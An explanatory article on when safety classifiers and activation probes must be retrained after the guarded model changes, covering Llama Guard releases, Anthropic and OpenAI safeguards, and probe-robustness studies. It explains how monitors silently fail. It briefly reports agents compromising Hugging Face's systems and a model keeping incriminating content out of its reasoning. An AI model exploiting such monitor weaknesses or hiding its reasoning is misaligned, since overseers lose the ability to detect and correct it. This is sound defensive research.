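# When a change in the guarded model forces its safety classifier to be retrained

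## How a safety classifier depends on the model it guards

A safety classifier labels a language model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. It is usually a separate model, much smaller than the one it protects (the guarded model). It scores each input or output, and when the score is high enough, the system blocks the exchange, cuts the reply short or sends the case to a more careful check.

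Developers can change the filter without changing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Developers can also change a filter while the model is in use. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, without introducing a new model.

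The opposite case, in which the model changes and the developer would like to keep the filter, is harder. Developers replace language models often, and with each replacement (the successor) they have to decide whether they can keep the filter. The answer depends first on what the filter takes as input.

### Four places to put a classifier

A safety classifier can take as input the prompt, the output, both, or the guarded model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. A classifier that reads prompts or outputs is called a text classifier, and one that reads activations is called a probe.

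A prompt classifier reads only the prompt, so it gives the same prompts the same scores and makes the same mistakes after the guarded model is replaced. But the replacement can change how much harm the classifier's blocks prevent. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and had another language model judge whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious. Of all the prompts, whatever their label, only 509 (8.5%) drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models. Of those 509, 159 drew one from exactly one model, and 18 from all seven.

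Across the whole collection, the prompt and reply labels agreed for 50.46% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. That figure probably overstates the gap, because two of the four prompt sources use "malicious" to mean prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), which is different from a harmful request. The counts of failures per model don't have this problem, and they suggest that whether blocking a given prompt prevents harm may depend on the model.

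An output classifier reads what the guarded model writes, so its input changes with every new model, though the change may be as slight as a different way of wording refusals. A harmful reply can also sometimes look innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced a pair of classifiers at Anthropic, one for the prompt and one for the output alone, with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens (word fragments) as the model produces it, with the prompt still in its input. Testers who tried to break the two systems found 0.00885 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts against the exchange classifier and 0.01871 against the older pair.

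The two systems in that comparison guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers thought this made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. This assumes that a text classifier performs much the same on one guarded model as on another. The assumption is reasonable, but an exchange classifier can draw nearly all its signal from the reply, which changes when a successor replaces the guarded model. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, on prompts with their replies, three in four of its flags were correct, compared with one in fourteen when the replies were withheld. The drop was far smaller for four other classifiers in the same experiment, and nearly half of their flags were still correct on the prompt alone.

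A probe works differently. At each token it multiplies the guarded model's activations by a set of learned weights and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the vector of activations, W holds one learned weight for each number in ψ, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model has already computed ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues put a probe on all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which took about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small separate model takes roughly 8 billion. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a separate classifier takes 50 to 90 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, while a probe that shares the guarded model's computation takes 4 milliseconds.

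The saving need not reduce accuracy. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a probe slightly outscored a separate classifier on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations. But the paper's probes were attached to a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, and a successor has different weights. The numbers in W fit the activations of one particular model. If the successor's activation vectors have a different length, the multiplication is impossible. If they have the same length but a different internal arrangement, the probe still produces scores, but they may be meaningless.

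Unlike a probe, a text classifier does not need the guarded model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned their text classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used that design to guard Claude Opus 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their probe for Sonnet 4.5 had to use Sonnet 4.5's own activations.

Many current systems combine a probe with a text classifier. In the production version of that system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to the text classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar two-stage system for cybersecurity. In such a system, a text classifier that would still work on a successor model can fail because the probe doesn't flag the successor's dangerous exchanges and so never passes them on.

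### Measuring a classifier

The threshold is the score at or above which the classifier flags an item. Once a developer sets it, four measures can be calculated from the numbers of harmful and harmless items that are flagged and not flagged. For example, if a classifier flags 1% of 10,000 harmless exchanges and 90% of 100 harmful ones, it raises 100 false alarms and catches 90 of the harmful exchanges.

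| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | false alarms ÷ all harmless items | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall | catches ÷ all harmful items | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Precision | catches ÷ (catches + false alarms) | 90 ÷ 190 = 47% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 62% |

So a classifier that errs on only one harmless exchange in a hundred is wrong more than half the times it raises a flag. The reason is that harmful exchanges are rare, and how rare depends partly on the guarded model. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 1.5% of the replies from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 were harmful, against 6.19% from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Suppose the classifier from the example kept its 1% and its 90% on both models. Its precision would be about 58% on Qwen's replies and 86% on Gemma's, with no change in the classifier at all.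 (About half the prompts there were malicious by label. In ordinary traffic harm is rarer and precision lower.)

Developers often set the threshold by deciding how many refusals they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold chosen this way depends on the conversations used to set it. If a successor model's harmless replies score slightly higher, the same threshold will flag more of them.

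Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Researchers like it because it lets them compare classifiers whose scores are on different scales, but it can hide a serious failure. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* tests ShieldGemma, a text classifier from Google, against two sets of harmless prompts. With ordinary instructions as the harmless set, AUROC was 0.99, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. With harmless prompts that look dangerous, AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.86, which might still seem usable, but recall at the same false-positive rate fell to between 0.15 and 0.31, so the classifier missed more than two thirds of the harmful prompts. WildGuard, another text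 classifier, kept its recall at 0.975 or above with both sets, so the harder prompts don't cause this drop in every classifier.

### Four kinds of change

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it now meets. When a successor arrives, it helps to separate four cases:

- The classifier cannot read the new data at all. Example: the successor accepts speech and the classifier takes only text.
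- The data look different, but the right labels are the same. Example: the successor gives the same advice in replies twice as long.
- Harmful items become rarer or more common. Example: the successor refuses more requests, so fewer of its replies are harmful.
- The definition of harm changes. Example: Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic had blocked on Fable 5, but still block the same search in compiled programs.

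When the classifier cannot read the data, there is no score to measure. The other three cases have standard names, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines each by what stays fixed.

If the data look different but each item would still get the same label, the change is a covariate shift. One example is Twitter's decision in 2017 to raise the limit on a tweet from 140 to 280 characters. Length does not make an opinion more or less favourable, so in principle a sentiment classifier should be unaffected. But a classifier trained before the change has seen no tweets longer than 140 characters and may classify them poorly. A safety classifier is in the same position when a new version of the guarded model writes in a different style. Knowing that a change is a covariate shift is not enough to predict whether performance will drop.

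In a prior probability shift, the proportion of harmful items changes, but the harmful items as a group look the same as before, and so do the harmless ones. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, while precision changes, and F1 with it. The scores are easy to correct with Bayes' theorem. The method, set out in *Shift Happens* (2021), is to multiply the classifier's odds by the new ratio of harmful to harmless items and divide by the old ratio. If half the training items were harmful but only one in a hundred is harmful now, a score of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) corresponds to an even chance that the item is harmful. The correction doesn't change how the items are ranked, so for a system that only flags or passes items, it is equivalent to moving the threshold.

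A changed definition is a concept shift, which González and colleagues call the hardest type of shift for any learned model. Nothing in the new data reveals the shift, because the text is the same as before and the right answer is different. Someone has to supply the new answer, possibly as newly labelled examples.

A new version of the guarded model usually changes both how often harmful replies occur and what the harmful or harmless replies look like. For example, a model that refuses more often produces fewer harmful replies, but the added refusals also change the makeup of the harmless group. The simple correction assumes that each group looks as it did before, and González and colleagues warn that this condition is hard to meet or verify in practice. A developer who believes that harm has only become rarer should check the classifier's recall on the new model's replies before relying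 on it.

### What a developer can do, from cheapest to dearest

A safety classifier can sometimes be left unchanged when the model it guards changes. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 but revised the cybersecurity ones. "The same safeguards" can mean the same policy and design, without every weight being identical. A developer that keeps a classifier still needs to test it, because otherwise it is assuming that the classifier works.

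Next comes recalibration, which resets the threshold or rescales the scores without changing the classifier's weights. The developer needs a sample of harmless exchanges with the successor to set the false-positive rate, and enough harmful ones to measure the remaining recall. Recalibration helps when scores have drifted up or down together, but does little when harmful and harmless items have become mixed in the ranking. For example, the ShieldGemma figures already give recall at a 1% false-positive rate for each set of harmless prompts, which is what a reset threshold would achieve, and recall was still below a third on the harder set.

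Some classifiers are language models that receive a written policy along with each item. When a definition changes, the developer can edit the policy instead of retraining the classifier, if the classifier follows the new wording. Cunningham and colleagues also built their classifiers from a written document, which they call a constitution, but they used it to produce training data. Editing the constitution therefore doesn't change a classifier's behavior until the developer retrains it.

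Fine-tuning changes the classifier's weights, and most of the effort goes into labelling the data. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on just under 30,000 labelled pairs of prompt and reply. A language model supplied the labels, and two people checked its labels on 1,050 pairs. The classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.60 before fine-tuning and from 0.65 to 0.81 after. Several of the classifiers had started with a different definition of what to flag, so much of the gain probably came from learning the new definition.

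Rebuilding a safety classifier usually requires new data and a new round of attacks on the retrained classifier. For its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks (attempts to get round safeguards) that most concerned it, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated attackers. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system of Cunningham and colleagues.

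Probes only partly fit this ranking. Training a new one takes little computation, and in the same study about a quarter of the training exchanges was enough. But the developer still needs those labelled exchanges and must run them through the new guarded model.

The sensible order of checks starts with those that need no measurement. The reasons developers have given for retraining released classifiers are a guide to which changes matter in practice. After that:

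1. Find out whether any part of the filter reads activations, and treat that part as unproven on the successor.
2. Compare what the successor takes in and produces with what the classifier accepts, including images, audio, tool calls and an agent's actions.
3. Compare lengths, above all where the successor writes a long reasoning trace (intermediate text before its final answer) or handles longer contexts.
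4. Look for writing styles and languages that the classifier's training data did not cover.
5. Set the harm taxonomy that the classifier learned, its list of harm categories with their definitions, beside the one now in force.
6. Run the old classifier on labelled outputs from the successor at the old threshold, and choose the cheapest repair that brings recall and the false-positive rate back to an acceptable level.

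## Why developers have retrained released classifiers

Meta has released a new version of its safety classifier, Llama Guard, with most generations of its Llama language models. Its reasons have differed between versions, and some of them have nothing to do with the guarded model, so the timing of the releases alone doesn't show that a new model needs a new classifier.

### Six releases of Llama Guard

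*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version of the classifier. Companies had built the existing moderation tools for online content. Each tool enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish users' requests from models' answers. Llama Guard is a language model that receives a list of harm categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. The probability of that first word serves as the score. Later versions work the same way.

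| Version | Date | Base model | Harm categories | What it covers | Main reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 | English text | Older moderation tools did not suit chatbots |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | Text | A shared industry taxonomy |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Text in eight languages, search and code-interpreter calls | New abilities of Llama 3.1 |
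| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Text | Lower running cost |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | November 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 13 | English text with one image | Earlier versions could not read images |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | 14 | Text in the same eight languages, several images | New abilities of Llama 4, in a single classifier |

Meta trained Llama Guard 2 to apply a new definition of unsafe content. According to the Llama Team's *Meta Llama Guard 2* (2024), Meta relabelled the first version's training examples under 11 categories, based on a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. The new categories cover subjects that the old ones didn't, such as privacy, intellectual property and specialised medical or legal advice. Meta wanted a common standard because classifiers that follow different policies are hard to compare.

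On Meta's new test set, the first version of Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.665 and Llama Guard 2 had 0.915. Meta attributed the low score to the move from 6 categories to 11, which the old classifier had not learned. But some of the gap came from the threshold, which Meta set at 0.5 for both versions. Meta also reported that the first version's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.854. An area that large means its F1 must have been at least about 0.70 at some other threshold, so recalibration would have recovered a little of the difference, and possibly more. The first version can also take a different list of categories in its prompt, but Meta does not report whether it tried that here.

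With Llama Guard 3 8B, the guarded model's abilities became the stated reason for retraining. Meta's model card (the document that describes a released model), *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, describes the classifier as "designed to support Llama 3.1 capabilities". These include eight languages and two kinds of tool call, one for searching the web and one for running code.

Meta needed new training data for the search and code-interpreter tools. For searches, Llama 3 wrote replies based on results from a search engine. For code, one language model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and another model without safety training wrote code that complied with them. Llama Guard 2 could process such exchanges but classified them poorly. In Meta's test, it flagged 67% of the harmless code-interpreter items, compared with 12.5% for its replacement.

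Meta fine-tuned the small version from a one-billion-parameter model for a different purpose. *Llama Guard 3 1B INT4* gives the aim as lower deployment cost, with a compressed variant for mobile devices. A developer could have had good reason to switch to the small version even if the old classifier still worked and the guarded model had not changed.

Developers had less choice about retraining when the guarded model began to accept images. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* that the earlier versions took only text, so they could not judge a question about a photograph. They trained the new classifier on 22,500 labelled pairs of prompt and image, and on 40,034 labelled examples that also included a reply. Some of these were text examples from Llama Guard 3 with dummy images attached.

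The same release widened the definition of a privacy violation. If a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks who it is, a reply that tries to identify the person now counts as unsafe, even if the name is wrong. This rule was unnecessary for a classifier that handled only text.

Llama Guard 4 brought the text and image versions back together. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, according to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, project-free-llama's copy of Meta's model card. Each of Scout's expert layers has one shared block, sixteen specialised blocks, and a router that chooses among the specialised ones. Meta removed the routers and specialised blocks, then fine-tuned the smaller model that remained. The training data combined examples from the Llama Guard 3 text and image classifiers with new multilingual examples and new prompts containing several images.

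The gains over Llama Guard 3 were uneven. In Meta's tests of replies, F1 rose by 17 percentage points on prompts with several images and by 8 points both on English text and on prompts with one image. Across the seven other languages, F1 did not rise and recall fell by 2 points. The gain on prompts with several images was largest partly because the old classifier accepts one image at a time, so Meta gave it only the last image of each prompt. For a developer with a text-only model and mostly non-English users, upgrading would have barely improved accuracy.

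### Several changes at once

Each Llama Guard release changed at least two things at once. Llama Guard 3 8B added support for tool use and more languages, but it also used a newer base model and added two categories, elections and defamation, that Llama 3.1 did not obviously require. Meta had left these categories out of Llama Guard 2 because judging them takes up-to-date facts. When it added them in Llama Guard 3, it warned that applications highly sensitive to those harms would need a more complex system.

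The base model is the hardest of these changes to separate from the rest. Meta built every version of Llama Guard from a Llama model of the generation it was then releasing or had recently released. A stronger base may make a better classifier whatever model it guards, and a company that has just trained one can readily use it. Developers can also reuse much of their labelled data, as Meta did for Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4. A developer with both may train a new classifier at a launch even if the old one still works, so a release date close to a model launch is weak evidence that the launch forced the retraining.

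The model card for Llama Guard 2 compares it with the first Llama Guard on some public datasets. On one of these, BeaverTails, which labels replies under a stricter policy than Meta's, F1 rose from 0.599 to 0.736, though the false-positive rate also rose, from 3.5% to 5.9%. Both classifiers were tested on the same replies, so a new guarded model cannot explain the improvement. Llama Guard 2 would probably have been worth having even if Meta had never replaced Llama 2.

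Meta then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails' training examples. F1 rose by 0.116 to 0.852, and the false-positive rate rose to 10.1%. The F1 gain is nearly as large as the 0.137 difference between the two versions. The base model was again the same, and most of the gain probably came from learning what BeaverTails counts as unsafe.

The companies' own test sets can mislead in the other direction. Llama Guard 2's model card gives it an F1 of 0.915 and a false-positive rate of 4.0%, while Llama Guard 3's card lists Llama Guard 2 at 0.877 and 8.1%. Between the two cards, Meta changed its test and its list of harm categories but not the classifier's weights. The lower scores could suggest that the old classifier had deteriorated, when it may just have been tested on harder items or against new definitions. A test set built for a new classifier will tend to favour it, since both follow the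 same policy.

A developer could test directly whether a change in the guarded model makes the old classifier less accurate by running that classifier, at its old threshold, on replies from the old model and its successor, with the same prompts and the same definition of harm. The model cards for Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 don't report this test. They compare old and new classifiers on a single set of items, which helps a developer decide whether to adopt the new classifier but doesn't show whether the change in the guarded model affected the old one.

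Meta does make one claim about moving a classifier between models, which is that a newer classifier can guard older models. *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as designed for the Llama 4 models, but also as compatible with the Llama 3 models and a "drop-in replacement" for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3. Meta evidently thought a text or image classifier could guard a model from a different generation. The page gives no measurements to support this. It is also easier for a classifier with wider coverage to guard an older model than for an older classifier to guard a model with new abilities.

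The history supports some reasons for retraining much better than others. Llama Guard 3 Vision is the clearest case, because the older classifiers could not accept images. Tool calls are the next clearest, because the old classifier accepted them but Meta measured a high error rate. Even in these two cases, the cause was a new ability that a developer could switch off. A successor that still took only text and used no tools would not have created either problem. The revised taxonomy and the wish for a cheaper classifier could both have led to a new version even if the guarded model had not changed.

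Developers did not give a new kind of attack as the main reason for any of the six releases. Attacks mattered more to Cunningham and colleagues, who redesigned Anthropic's classifiers to withstand more of them and to reduce the computation they required, by a factor of 40 in the production system.

### Classifiers at model launches

Unlike Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their main classifiers for download with version numbers. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from announcements and from system cards, the safety reports published with new models.

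In 2026, Anthropic changed its safeguards both at model launches and between them. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it wrote that it had spent months improving the safeguards and had deliberately made them cautious. It said they were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it planned to refine them after launch to reduce false positives. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and building cutting-edge AI.

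The first published revision came on June 11, two days after the date of the system card, when Anthropic changed its description of the safeguard on AI development. A version that falls back to an Opus model had replaced the initial one. Fable 5 itself had not changed.

Anthropic also changed the biology safeguards separately from its model launches. It loosened them on Fable 5 without releasing a new model, and kept the same ones when it released Fable 5.1. The cybersecurity safeguards did change with Fable 5.1, but the changes included the new rule on searching source code, which Anthropic could have adopted for Fable 5 as well.

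OpenAI has also launched models without announcing a major change in safeguards. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI kept the old classifier weights, but it suggests that a new version number alone was not a reason for a redesign.

OpenAI took a different course on cybersecurity in 2026. In February it deployed the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its internal risk framework. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "we have strengthened our cyber safeguards with each successive launch". For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's activations, and improved coverage of universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. Automated attackers had found many of these jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, its first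 model at the "Critical" cyber level, it put more effort into the model's own refusals and into safeguards that can take several conversations into account.

These changes suggest that developers may also retrain a classifier because a more capable model can make each missed case more harmful, a reason absent from the Llama Guard history. If a successor model produces as many harmful replies as before and the classifier's recall is unchanged, but each reply could do ten times the damage, then the expected damage from misses is also ten times as high. A developer might then retrain the classifier, or add another safeguard, without any sign that the classifier's performance has dropped.

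OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detail about what happened to each part of the filter. OpenAI kept the overall design for catching misuse, in which fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and pass them to a slower model that reasons about whether to block the reply. The fast classifiers include an "updated version" of the topic classifiers OpenAI used with GPT-5.5 and earlier models. The card does not explain what prompted the update or whether it involved new weights, new thresholds or both.

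OpenAI also added a monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions outside what the user asked for, such as deleting data or moving it without permission. The monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions as well as the conversation, and can pause or end a task. OpenAI had developed a similar system for internal use, and strengthened its internal controls after its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The new monitor covers a new kind of harm and runs alongside the existing misuse classifiers.

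OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A monitor that depends on that text may therefore be less effective on Astra, even if the monitor's weights are unchanged.

Before release, OpenAI re-tested the safeguards against jailbreaks from earlier test periods and reported "no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks evaluated". It tested the model and its safeguards together, which is the right way to check whether the whole system is safe but gives little information about the classifiers alone. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The additional refusals could keep the combined result steady even if the classifiers had become worse at catching the attacks that Astra doesn't refuse. To decide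 whether to keep an old classifier, a developer also needs to know its recall on harmful replies from the new model.

OpenAI does state that one type of classifier requires new training for each new model. Its activation classifiers detect patterns that suggest the model is about to produce harmful content, and pause the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. Because activation patterns differ between models, the company writes, "activations classifiers are trained and tuned separately for each model". This reason applies even when the new model has no new abilities and the definition of harm stays the same.

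## Classifiers that read the guarded model's activations

A developer who, unlike OpenAI, kept using the old probe on a successor model would be assuming that the successor's activations mean roughly what the old model's did. Several studies from 2026 tested that assumption by freezing a probe and then changing the model or its activations. Their main results seem to conflict. In one study, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. In another, fine-tuning damaged about half of the probes, and in a third, the probes ranked prompts almost exactly as well as before. The results differ mostly because the researchers changed and measured different things.

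### How new weights change a probe's score

A linear probe gives each item a score

s = w·h + b

and flags the item if s reaches the threshold T. This is the earlier probe formula without the final conversion to a probability, with h for the activations at one layer and w for the learned weights. Training fixes w and b. The developer then chooses T, for example so that the probe flags 1% of a set of harmless prompts.

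The guarded model computes h by passing the prompt through its layers, so changing the layers' weights changes the h that the same prompt produces. The prompt's score then changes by w·(h_new − h_old). Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that h can move any distance at right angles to w without affecting the score. For example, suppose h had only two numbers and w were (1, 0). An update that moved a prompt's h from (2, 3) to (2, 7) would not change its score, but a move from (2, 3) to (3, 3) would raise it by 1.

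It also matters whether the scores move together. If every score rises by 1, the harmful prompts still rank above the same harmless ones, but more prompts of both kinds reach T. If some scores rise and others fall, harmful and harmless prompts become mixed and AUROC drops. Fine-tuning could cause either change. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues found in *Feature Drift* that a base model's features stay relevant after fine-tuning but activate in different patterns.

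Laboratories accept this dependence on one model's weights because probes cost so little to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. They estimate that a probe adds about 0.1%, though this figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' details confidential. Their best cheap probe, which smooths its scores from token to token, detected requests about biological weapons better than a separate classifier costing 2% as much to run as the guarded model, but less well than one costing 9%. The team had not yet tested the probes against attackers trying to fool them.

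### Artificial noise and real updates

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear toxicity classifier on a language model's last-token activations for online comments, scaled to length 1. They then simulated changes to the model by adding random noise to the activations for the test comments. AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of its wrong answers, so a developer who monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure. The researchers concluded that developers should retrain such classifiers with every model update.

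However, the experiment did not include a model update, and the paper's appendix warns that real updates may behave differently. The paper also understates the noise, describing the level that caused the collapse, 0.02, as a turn of about 1°. By the paper's definition, random noise of that size is added to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so its total length is 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns a vector of length 1 by about 31°.

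Real updates can turn activations that far without much harm to a probe's performance. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, then ran them on versions that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning fine-tuned on text written by a stronger reasoning model. Distillation turned the activations of individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38°, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.011 on the main test set. This is probably because random noise moves each prompt in its own direction, while an update tends to move similar prompts together. However, Sahoo and colleagues report the same collapse when they add one fixed vector to every embedding. That is hard to explain, because a fixed vector should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and keep their order.

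Sahoo and colleagues also concluded that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes harmful content harder to separate from harmless content. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so size could explain the difference. Tsatsos compared models of equal size and found that, on all eight successors (four distilled and four instruction-tuned), a newly trained probe separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than the original probe had on the base model.

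*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested a wider range of real updates. Duan trained probes on versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 for four tasks, then updated the models in up to twelve ways. Some updates were quantizations, which store the model's weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small matrices added to the original weights. Merged LoRA folds those matrices into the weights, and QLoRA fine-tunes a quantized model. The study completed 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and random seed.

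| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large in both models. The exact percentages are less reliable than 2,520 cells would suggest, because the cells come from only two models and seven fine-tuning methods. LoRA and merged LoRA also failed in almost exactly the same cells. This shows that the change in weights causes the failures however the developer serves the model, but it also means that the merged cells add little independent evidence.

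How often the probes degraded also depended on what they were monitoring for. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. The 57% figure is probably due partly to the choice of updates, because two of the seven fine-tuning methods trained the model to remove personal information from text. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's replies and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts.

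A developer shouldn't assume from these figures that probes for refusal are safe, because the same kind of probe can evidently keep its performance after one fine-tune and lose some of it after another. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, followed Duan's procedure with the same prompts Duan had used for the refusal task. After they fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on refusals, the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average.

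### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A probe in use always has a threshold, but AUROC does not depend on it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured both AUROC and performance at a fixed threshold. They set the threshold T so that each probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and T fixed through 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 results.

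AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, so all 18 probes would have passed Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. These are six of the 18:

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.40, 0.79 | 0.917, 0.911 |
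| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.41, 0.68 | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 0.37, 0.43 | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last post-training step | 1.1 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.74, 0.37 | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which on 10,000 harmless prompts means about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100. (The ratio in the table is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from 15.12 ÷ 1.01.) Recall also doubled, because the probe was flagging more prompts of both kinds, harmful and harmless. In the last row, the probe flagged fewer of both and missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts. A developer would probably hear about the first failure from users, but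 the second could go unnoticed.

A simple calculation shows how the ranking can survive such large changes. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To flag 1% of them, T must be 2.33. If an update then raises every score by δ, the false-positive rate becomes

FPR = 1 − Φ(2.33 − δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 1 − Φ(1.83), or about 3.4%. A shift of 1.3 gives 1 − Φ(1.03), or about 15%.

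Now suppose harmful prompts have a mean score of 2 and the same spread. AUROC is about 0.92 before and after the shift, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. But recall at T rises from 37% to 83%. The Mistral base model had almost the same AUROC, and its update had almost the same effects, so a uniform shift of about 1.3 standard deviations nearly reproduces the worst case in the study.

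The last row of the table is consistent with a downward shift in scores. If harmful prompts start with a mean score of 2.8 and every score falls by 0.9, the false-positive rate drops from 1% to about 0.06% and recall from 68% to 33%.

An update can also change how widely the scores spread. In the example, if the standard deviation grew from 1 to 1.2 and the mean stayed at 0, the false-positive rate would rise to about 2.6%. Shire and Kim's two-moment model shifts and stretches the old scores of harmless prompts until their mean and standard deviation match the new ones, then counts how many reach T. They tested it on 63 combinations of update and layer, and in 57 its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in the false-positive rate. The rate had changed by more than that factor in 22 of the 63. The model's estimate was within the factor in 17 of these, compared with 9 for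 a version that allowed only a shift. Because the model needs the new scores, it can explain a change only after the update.

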